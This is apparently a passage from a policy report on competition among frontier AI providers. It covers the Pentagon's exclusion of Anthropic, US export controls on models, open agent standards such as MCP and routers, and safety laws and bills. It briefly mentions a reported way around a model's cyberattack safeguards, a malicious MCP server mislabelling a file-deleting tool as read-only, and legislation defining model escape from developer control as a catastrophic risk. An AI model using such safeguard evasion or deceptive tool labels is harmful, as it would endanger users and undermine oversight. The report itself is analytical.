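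Besanson also considers a provider that keeps its best model for selected customers. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against cyberattacks. This restriction excluded about 95 per cent of Anthropic's paying customers. In Besanson's model, the advantage lasts as long as the provider withholds access. In practice, it would also end when a rival sold an equally capable model. Besanson accepts that safety can justify such limits, and points out that the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

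The model's main weakness on this question is that it has only one AI provider. Other suppliers appear only indirectly, as one reason η might be high. The model therefore shows how an alternative would restrain a supplier, but not whether three or four providers would compete for a mistreated customer or quietly settle on the same poor terms.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike a start-up, a government has a great deal of power over its AI supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions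 but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

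Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth also banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

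OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract's main terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The weapons clause seems weaker than Anthropic's outright ban, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, and that its models will run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* reports that, according to an American official, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected.

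OpenAI's deal gives it more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs and can update its own safety software around the models, and its staff with security clearances are involved in the work. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The fear that a supplier might interfere with its product therefore doesn't explain well why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and accepted OpenAI. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. If he is right, OpenAI's control may be weaker in practice than OpenAI suggests.

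Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. As evidence, she cited an email in which a senior Pentagon official told Amodei, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

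The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an adversary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court read the other law as covering manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive. The court's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so.

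Competition helped the Pentagon because it had other suppliers ready, so no single company could decide what the military's software would and would not do. But the availability of those suppliers also took away much of Anthropic's power to refuse. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million by saying no, while the Pentagon could get something similar elsewhere.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes. The designations went much further, and Anthropic says they have cost it billions of dollars in business. In a dissent from the September decision, Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers competing for one powerful customer may therefore find it harder to hold to their principles than a supplier with no competitors.

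Still, a sole supplier might have done no better. If the Pentagon had had no other supplier, Anthropic's refusal would have carried more weight, but Hegseth would also have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. A government that can't turn to a rival when a company refuses is more tempted to take control of that company.

### When Washington cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

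Officials had apparently heard of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

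Having several providers did help people who could manage without the newest models. Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5 remained available, so a Canadian law firm that used Fable 5 to draft contracts could have switched to one of those. But on 26 June, after a request from the US government, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners. The US government would therefore also have had influence over the model of a foreign customer who left Anthropic to get OpenAI's newest one.

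Competition penalizes a company that cuts off its customers, because they take their money to a rival. Customers can't punish a government by changing suppliers, because it loses no sales of its own when it cuts off foreigners and can make the same demand of every company on its territory. OpenAI complied after only a request.

The US government may also have more legal power over foreign users than they expected. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, did not count as an export. But its June order treated API access to an AI model as something it could control. Mayer Brown describes this as a break with past practice and notes that a customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If courts accept the new reading, the government could restrict foreign access to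 many other American AI services. Sobhan reports that some European politicians called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI.

### What has to be true for rivals to help

A rival is useful only if its AI is about as good for the job. According to Lin's order, news reports around seven weeks after Trump's ban said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and Amodei was discussing further collaboration with White House officials. Anthropic's rivals could apparently replace Claude for many purposes, but not for finding security flaws. Anthropic's lead in this area restored some of the bargaining power it had lost in February. A similar lead would protect a less scrupulous company just as well.

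Customers also need to be able to leave a provider. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and a hospital with a handful of technicians might need longer. Shared standards can make switching easier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* recommends open-weight models to governments because a supplier cannot take them back.

Providers must not collude, because customers gain nothing by switching companies if both offer the same bad terms. But the lack of an agreement between providers also made it easy for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic. OpenAI says that several leading labs broadly share its objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) lists OpenAI employees among those who supported its attempt to suspend the exclusion. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused the Pentagon's terms, Hegseth would have had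 to give way or try to compel them. Competition law may forbid companies to agree on such a refusal, even for reasons unrelated to profit.

Finally, the providers must not all depend on one party that can stop them all at once, such as a cloud company, a shared investor or, as in June, a government. A Canadian law firm that wanted protection from another order like June's would probably have to turn to China, the only other large source of frontier models, and the Chinese government could cut it off too.

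## What do open standards change?

A customer who switches AI providers needs the new one to work with their files, calendars and other software. Three open standards now cover the main connections. They make part of the move much cheaper, but they don't help with everything a customer has built around a model.

### What each standard connects

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data, such as a document archive or a booking system. If five AI applications each need a separate connector to each of 20 business systems, that takes 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each system has to support it only once, which takes 25 implementations.

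Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard which came from Google, connects one AI agent to another. An agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and another company's agent can read the card and hand over a task. A manufacturer's purchasing agent could ask a shipping company's agent for a quote, even if the two companies built their agents with different software. Before A2A, developers had to write new code for every pairing, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The standard also makes it easier to build the large networks of agents that worry Tomašev and colleagues, but a common message format should make those networks easier to monitor.

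The third standard covers requests from an application to a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta each have their own format, so developers have to rewrite code when they change models. Many other companies have copied OpenAI's format, and in January 2026 it became the basis of an open specification called Open Responses. Developers can use it to send the same request to models from several companies. The early adopters that InfoQ (2026) lists are intermediaries, such as OpenRouter and Hugging Face, and makers of software for running models locally. Anthropic and Google are not on the list, so an intermediary may have to translate requests to their models.

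### One request, step by step

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant when the lease on the firm's office expires. The firm keeps its leases in an archive, and a small program called an MCP server gives AI applications access to it. The application the lawyer types into is called the host, and it contains a client that communicates with the server.

1. The client asks the server what tools it offers. The server returns a list, which includes a tool named "search_leases", a description of what it does, and the input it needs (an address).
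2. The host gives the model the lawyer's question and the list. The model replies with the name of the tool and the address to search for. It never contacts the archive itself.
3. The host shows the lawyer what the model wants to do and waits for approval.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the address to the server. The server checks that the lawyer may see the file and returns the relevant clause. If it needs more information, such as which floor, it returns a question instead, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached.
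5. The host passes the clause to the model, which writes a reply for the lawyer.

The Model Context Protocol specification *Tools* (2026) illustrates the same sequence with a weather service. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it lets developers decide how to design the application, so some hosts may skip the third step.

### Swapping the model

If the firm replaces Claude with Gemini, the archive server can stay as it is, because it communicates only with the client. The tools, their descriptions and the lawyer's permissions don't change. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host also keeps the full conversation, so the firm can give it to the new model. But this helps only if the firm controls the host. If its lawyers work in Claude's own app, Anthropic runs the host, and the firm has to replace that too.

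The exchange between the host and the model does change. The firm needs a contract with Google, and it has to adapt its requests unless both models accept the same format. A common format still leaves some gaps. Open Responses' *Specification*, for example, allows a provider to store the conversation, so that the application sends only the newest message and a reference number for the previous reply. Another provider can't use that number, so the application has to send it the whole conversation, which is possible only if the application kept a copy.

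Providers can also return a model's reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can send it back to the same provider to continue a task, but can't read it or usefully pass it to a competitor. And each provider may add its own features, such as a web search that OpenAI runs on its servers. An application that relies on this search needs a substitute when it moves to another provider.

Finally, Gemini may use the same tools differently. It might search for the tenant's name where Claude searched for the address, or answer from memory without searching. The protocol allows both, so the firm can find such problems only by testing.

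### What the customer has to redo

| What the customer has built | What it can take along | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to tools | The MCP servers | Tests with the new model |
| Stored memories | Any notes the provider lets it export | Loading them into the new system and checking how the model uses them |
| A fine-tuned closed model | Its own training examples | The fine-tuning, because the old provider keeps the weights |
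| Tested prompts | The text | The tests, and often some of the wording |
| Security approval | Its list of requirements | The review of the new provider |
| A bundled discount | Nothing | The negotiation |

Another standard, Agent Skills, helps a little with the prompts. It packages instructions, scripts and reference material so that different companies' agents can load them when needed. A bank could write down once how it checks a loan application and give the package to any compatible agent. The bank would still have to test whether a new agent follows the instructions as reliably as the old one.

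Marciniak also counts staff skills and security processes among the costs of switching providers. The OECD expects security to matter more as agents get deeper access to companies' computer systems. This could raise switching costs and favour large companies that sell AI and security products together.

Suppose a move costs $200,000, of which $80,000 is for rewriting connectors, and the new provider would save the customer $20,000 a month. The move pays for itself after ten months, or after six if MCP makes the rewriting unnecessary. But a model typically stays on the OECD's frontier of price and quality for only a few months, so the old provider may well have caught up by the time the customer recovers its costs. Standards would help more if they also made testing and security reviews cheaper.

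### Do customers use several providers?

Many developers and companies use models from more than one provider. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey combined open and closed models, Microsoft uses Claude alongside OpenAI's models, and no provider dominates use on OpenRouter.

But a company that uses several providers can't necessarily switch between them easily. It might use Claude for programming and ChatGPT for marketing for years, and find each as hard to replace as a sole supplier. OpenRouter's figures show how use is divided among providers on a given day, but not how often a particular customer switches.

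The OECD cites *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer and colleagues, as evidence that frequent changes at the frontier put pressure on both large technology companies and specialised AI labs. The study is good evidence that leaders change, but weaker evidence about customers, who may stay with a provider long after others have overtaken it.

The spread of MCP is easier to measure. In its July release notes, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase during the year. Automated systems often download the same software repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller. A better test of the standard's effect on competition would be whether companies that connect their tools through MCP change providers more often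 than similar companies that don't.

### Who controls the standards?

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the new foundation, whose eight top-tier members at launch included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation that year (InfoQ, 2025), and the project moved to the new foundation in August 2026. OpenAI contributed Open Responses in October, and Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, which brought the total to ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

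Rival companies have quickly adopted one another's standards. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support MCP, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud platforms. More than 150 organisations back A2A, though some may hardly use it.

The foundation had 190 members in May, when the Linux Foundation published *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), and 305 in October. They include customers such as the Royal Bank of Canada, as well as Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public. But suppliers have a lot of influence. Nalley, who chairs the governing board and wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), is a director at Amazon Web Services, and MCP's lead maintainer works at Anthropic. The foundation makes it harder for one company to take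 a standard away from its competitors. It offers less protection against a choice that suits all the large suppliers, such as leaving stored memories out of the standards.

Official bodies have mostly supported the companies' work. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims: to help industry develop standards and lead in international bodies, to encourage openly developed protocols, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST fears that if agents are unreliable or can't work together, the market could fragment and adoption could stall. In October it joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member. That month, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management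 Systems* (2026) continued a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. Progress on this work could make security reviews cheaper, because a company could check any provider's agents in the same way.

*Multi-Provider Inference API* (2025) proposes a way to send requests to several AI providers. It builds on OpenAI's format, which it describes as a de facto standard. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic standards. The IETF has not adopted it.

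### Who gains from a shared standard?

Lower switching costs reduce the most a provider can charge. If a rival offers an equally good service for $10 a month and switching costs $3 a month, a provider can charge up to $13 before customers leave. A standard that cuts the switching cost to $1 a month lowers that limit to $11.

Standards also help new companies enter the market. Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers. If a new AI company had to write its own connector for each of them, and each took a week, one engineer would need about 18 years. With MCP, its application can use the existing servers if their owners allow it. Although Anthropic has given away the protocol, the new company doesn't get Claude's directory, which brings those servers millions of users a day.

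The OECD warns that common standards can strengthen whoever moved first, by creating an ecosystem around one company's products and making exclusive bundles possible. Open Responses, an open standard built on OpenAI's format, could well have this effect. The Decoder points out that if the format becomes the default, competitors have to adapt to it while OpenAI's existing customers change nothing. OpenAI can also add features to its own service first and let competitors catch up. A commenter quoted by InfoQ called the choice of OpenAI's format "slightly ironic, but practical" and considered fragmentation the real nightmare.

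The commenter seems right about customers. Four incompatible formats would make it harder for them to switch providers, while a single format that slightly favours OpenAI would mainly require its competitors to write a translation program. Bundling is a bigger worry, because a company that sells office software, cloud computing and AI in one discounted package can follow every open standard and still be very expensive to leave.

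A standard can also lock in a poor early design. When the foundation took over MCP, one commenter on InfoQ thought the protocol had not yet proved mature or stable enough. MCP's developers originally designed it to connect a single application to a program on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Companies then began running MCP servers over the internet for many users. The old version opened a session between client and server, so a company running several copies of a server needed shared storage to keep track of sessions. In July 2026, the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now includes everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

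The maintainers could therefore still change the early design, but developers who had relied on sessions had to update their software. The maintainers also promised to keep any feature they are phasing out available for at least twelve months. Such changes will probably get harder as more companies depend on the protocol.

### One flaw in many products

The July version also fixed a security weakness. An application may use several login services, each of which issues a temporary code that the application exchanges for access. A malicious service could trick the application into sending it a code from a legitimate one, then use that code to gain access. Under the new rules, login services should identify themselves when they return a code, and the application must check that identity before using the code.

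Because the weakness was in the shared rules, a developer could follow them and still build a vulnerable product. With ten private protocols, an attacker who found a flaw in one would reach only that protocol's users. But each of the ten teams would have to find and fix its own flaws, with fewer outsiders looking for them. For MCP, the maintainers released the new rules and updated the four main software kits on the same day. Customers were protected only once their suppliers installed the update.

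A shared protocol also gives a malicious server more possible victims, since any compatible application can connect to it. Such a server might label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires applications to distrust these labels unless they come from a trusted server. Someone must then decide which servers to trust, and many customers will probably rely on a large AI company's directory.

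### Sending each task to a different model

A customer can also avoid choosing one provider by using a router to pick a model for each task. A small company may build the best model for tax law and still find few customers, because people type all their questions into one general assistant. Quirke and colleagues regard this habit and the cost of competing at the frontier as barriers to specialised models. A router could send tax questions to the small company's model even if the user had never heard of it. Shared request formats make this much easier, since the router doesn't need new code for every model.

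Some routers predict from the question which model will do well and choose that one. Others get answers from several models and pick the best. The second method gives the router more information, but the customer pays for every answer.

Routing can save a lot of money if most questions are easy. Suppose a frontier model costs 10 cents a question, a small model costs 1 cent, and the small model can handle 70 per cent of questions. A perfect router would lower the average cost to 3.7 cents. But if the router sends one hard question in five to the small model, which gets it wrong, then 6 per cent of all answers are wrong. If each error takes a dollar of staff time to correct, that adds an average of 6 cents per question and cancels most of the saving.

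The evidence that routers improve accuracy is weaker. Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a group of independent judges who are each right more often than not will usually be more accurate than a single judge. But AI models often make the same errors, and the routers in Chen's experiments improved accuracy only slightly. Specialised models are more likely to help where they have information that general models lack, such as recent case law.

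Routing also suits short questions better than long jobs. An agent that has worked on a program for six hours may have stored its conversation and encrypted reasoning with one provider, so switching models halfway could lose part of the work. A router is still useful as a backup between jobs. The IETF's *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a later version of the same draft, includes automatic switching when a provider fails.

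Successful routers would gain power over model companies, because a model the router never picks gets no customers through it. Quirke and colleagues want the programs that rate the models to be independent, but independence would be hard to maintain if a model company owned the router or paid it for traffic. A customer could check the router's choices by occasionally sending the same tasks directly to models it had passed over.

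## What does regulating frontier systems do to competition?

Governments regulate companies for safety and for economic reasons. Safety regulation aims to prevent harm, for example through compulsory tests, incident reports or licences. Economic regulation aims to stop a powerful company from exploiting its customers. It can set prices, require the company to serve everyone, or require its products to work with competitors' products. A government can also offer a public alternative.

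American airlines once had two federal regulators. One checked that aircraft were safe, and the other, the Civil Aeronautics Board, set fares and decided which airlines could fly between states. From 1950 to 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services and approved none. The current laws and bills on frontier AI are about safety, but a regulator that can refuse to license a model could also keep newcomers out.

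### Who has to comply?

A developer needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. Lawmakers therefore usually set a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For many models, this total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

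Some laws add a revenue threshold, so that a small company with a very large model has lighter duties.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Main duties | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and of others the European Commission designates | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the weights | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
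| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds, with an exemption for academic research at universities | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |
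| FRONTIER Act | In the July text, developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports for all, outside audits for larger developers | Revised bill in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Get approval before release | Bill in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Meet government safety standards and accept government testers | Discussion draft |

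The European rules have no exemption for low revenue. A company with $20 million in revenue and the 400-billion-weight model would have all the duties in the first row, unless it persuaded the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk, meaning a danger of very large-scale harm. The same company would have no duties under the Californian or New York law.

The penalties differ too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could be fined up to $600 million. For a company with $20 million in revenue, €15 million would be most of its annual revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

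### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's main requirements for frontier developers were to disclose information about their models, obtain a form of outside audit, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The draft would also have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

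Representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone build a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

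The July text has three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish reports on their models and report incidents, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, explains.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
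- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed private organisation must also assess whether they keep catastrophic risks acceptably low.

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post about the June draft, pointed out that a revenue threshold exempts a rich laboratory with nothing to sell yet, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The July text adds a spending test but keeps the revenue test, so such a laboratory could spend $10 billion and stay in the lowest tier. This helps newcomers compete, but a newcomer's model could be just as dangerous before the company has sold anything.

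The regulator could raise the thresholds in the July text but not lower them. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer behind the frontier could then build an equally capable model that the law doesn't cover. That is harmless if society has learned to cope with such models by then, but otherwise a growing number of the models the law was written for would fall outside it.

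Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

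Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

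Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The resulting SAFE draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

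Hashim and colleagues say only that the MONITOR and SAFE bills would apply to advanced or frontier models. How much either bill would burden small companies depends on which models its final text covers.

The Trump administration already reviews new models. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise its current practice, and report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In August, five Democratic senators criticised the officially voluntary review framework for unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office.

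Opaque rules probably favour established companies even when they apply to everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can meet lawmakers and White House officials to discuss the company's next releases. The founder of a ten-person start-up would struggle to get the same meeting, so a published checklist of requirements would help the start-up more than it would help OpenAI.

### What compliance costs a small company

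Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year for tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 25 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent. The expense might drive the smaller company out of business.

If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing. A company just above the threshold pays 1 per cent of its revenue, which is still forty times the giant's share but probably bearable. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million adds $2 million in revenue but faces a $5 million bill, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold for a while. Two companies with $300 million each would lose their exemption if they merged, which slightly favours a market with more providers.

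The July FRONTIER text would make the burden on covered companies even smaller. A developer in the middle tier has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so a duty costing $5 million would add at most 1.5 per cent to that spending. In the top tier, it would add at most 0.15 per cent.

Waiting for a licence can cost a company more than the paperwork does. If a start-up spends $10 million a month on staff and servers, a three-month wait costs it $30 million before it sells anything. A large company can cover its expenses during the wait by selling its existing models. A newcomer's best product could also be out of date by the time the regulator approves it. To protect competition, a licensing law would need deadlines for the regulator as well as exemptions for small companies.

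### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules that are supposed to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, and that it had supported SB 53 partly because the law spares companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

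Anthropic had taken this position before the dispute, in a 2025 policy framework that would exempt start-ups with low revenue or research spending. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case. Erin Houchin, the Republican co-sponsor, says in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that the bill brings accountability to the largest developers.

The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that these particular laws crush start-ups, but the labs may still have a commercial interest in regulation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open-weight ones, and that Sacks and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture there too. OpenAI told Axios that it supports open models within a national framework but had not explained how that would work.

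Companies also try to write the rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But the leading labs don't always want the same law. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for following the AI Act. If strict rules simply protected big companies, more of those companies would be asking for them.

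### What happened after Europe's privacy law

It is too early to know how frontier laws affect market concentration. California's law has applied for less than a year, and New York's doesn't apply yet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the most useful comparison because economists have measured its effect on small suppliers.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The increase in concentration had disappeared overall by the end of 2018,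 but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the rate of new arrivals. Some of the apps that left may have had few users or poor data protection, but fewer new apps also meant fewer successful ones later.

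These results support Sacks's general worry more than his specific charge. The GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, however small, while frontier laws cover only the few developers that can afford enormous training runs. The EU's AI rules come closest to the GDPR because they have no revenue exemption, but their computing-power threshold still excludes nearly every start-up.

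The study of websites points to another danger, which an exemption does not remove. Websites chose which suppliers to keep, and a cautious customer may prefer a well-known supplier when the law makes mistakes expensive. A hospital buying AI could likewise insist on a provider that has passed a federal audit. A small provider that was exempt and had not been audited would then lose the contract. Regulators could reduce this problem by offering small companies a cheaper, voluntary audit.

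### Treating AI companies as utilities

Narechania and Sitaraman want economic regulation as well. They draw on the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which governs businesses such as railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. Their proposals include rules on prices and access, government support for new competitors, a public option, and cooperative governance, under which an AI company's profits would go to its users instead of distant shareholders.

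Goldstein and Salib object most strongly to utility regulation. In its classic form, the government accepts a single supplier and controls its prices and quality, which avoids the cost of building duplicate railways or power lines. But AI changes quickly, and even leading experts disagree about how to improve it. Goldstein and Salib think the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make expensive bets, most of which will fail.

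Price regulation could discourage such a bet. Suppose a training run costs $2 billion and has a one-in-four chance of producing a model that earns $12 billion. The expected income is $3 billion, so the run is worth trying. If a regulator caps the income from a successful model at its cost plus 10 per cent, or $2.2 billion, the expected income falls to $550 million and no sensible company would pay for the run. The regulator could also let the company charge customers for failed runs, but then the company would have little reason to choose its experiments carefully.

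Goldstein and Salib suggest that even if AI were a natural monopoly, the best policy might be to do nothing for now. This is convincing while several companies still compete, but less so once one company has won. Price regulation would then discourage fewer risky investments by separate companies, and without it customers would have less protection than they had under competition.

They also describe a future in which price controls would achieve very little. In 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1 per cent. A regulator that took away all their profit would lower prices by only about 1 per cent. The example is deliberately speculative, but it shows why a company's size is a poor reason to regulate its prices.

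### A public option or a user cooperative

Goldstein and Salib object less strongly to the proposals that would add competition. They doubt that a state-funded lab would do well at the frontier, because it would have to compete for scarce chips and for engineers to whom Meta has reportedly offered $100 million. Public money might also just replace private investment that would have come anyway. They would support a public lab with a specific goal that companies were unlikely to pursue.

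A public provider could be useful without leading the field, though. It could stay close behind the leading companies and guarantee that schools and courts always had a supplier. Private followers already restrain prices, so the stronger reason for a public option is that it can't be bought or decide to leave the market.

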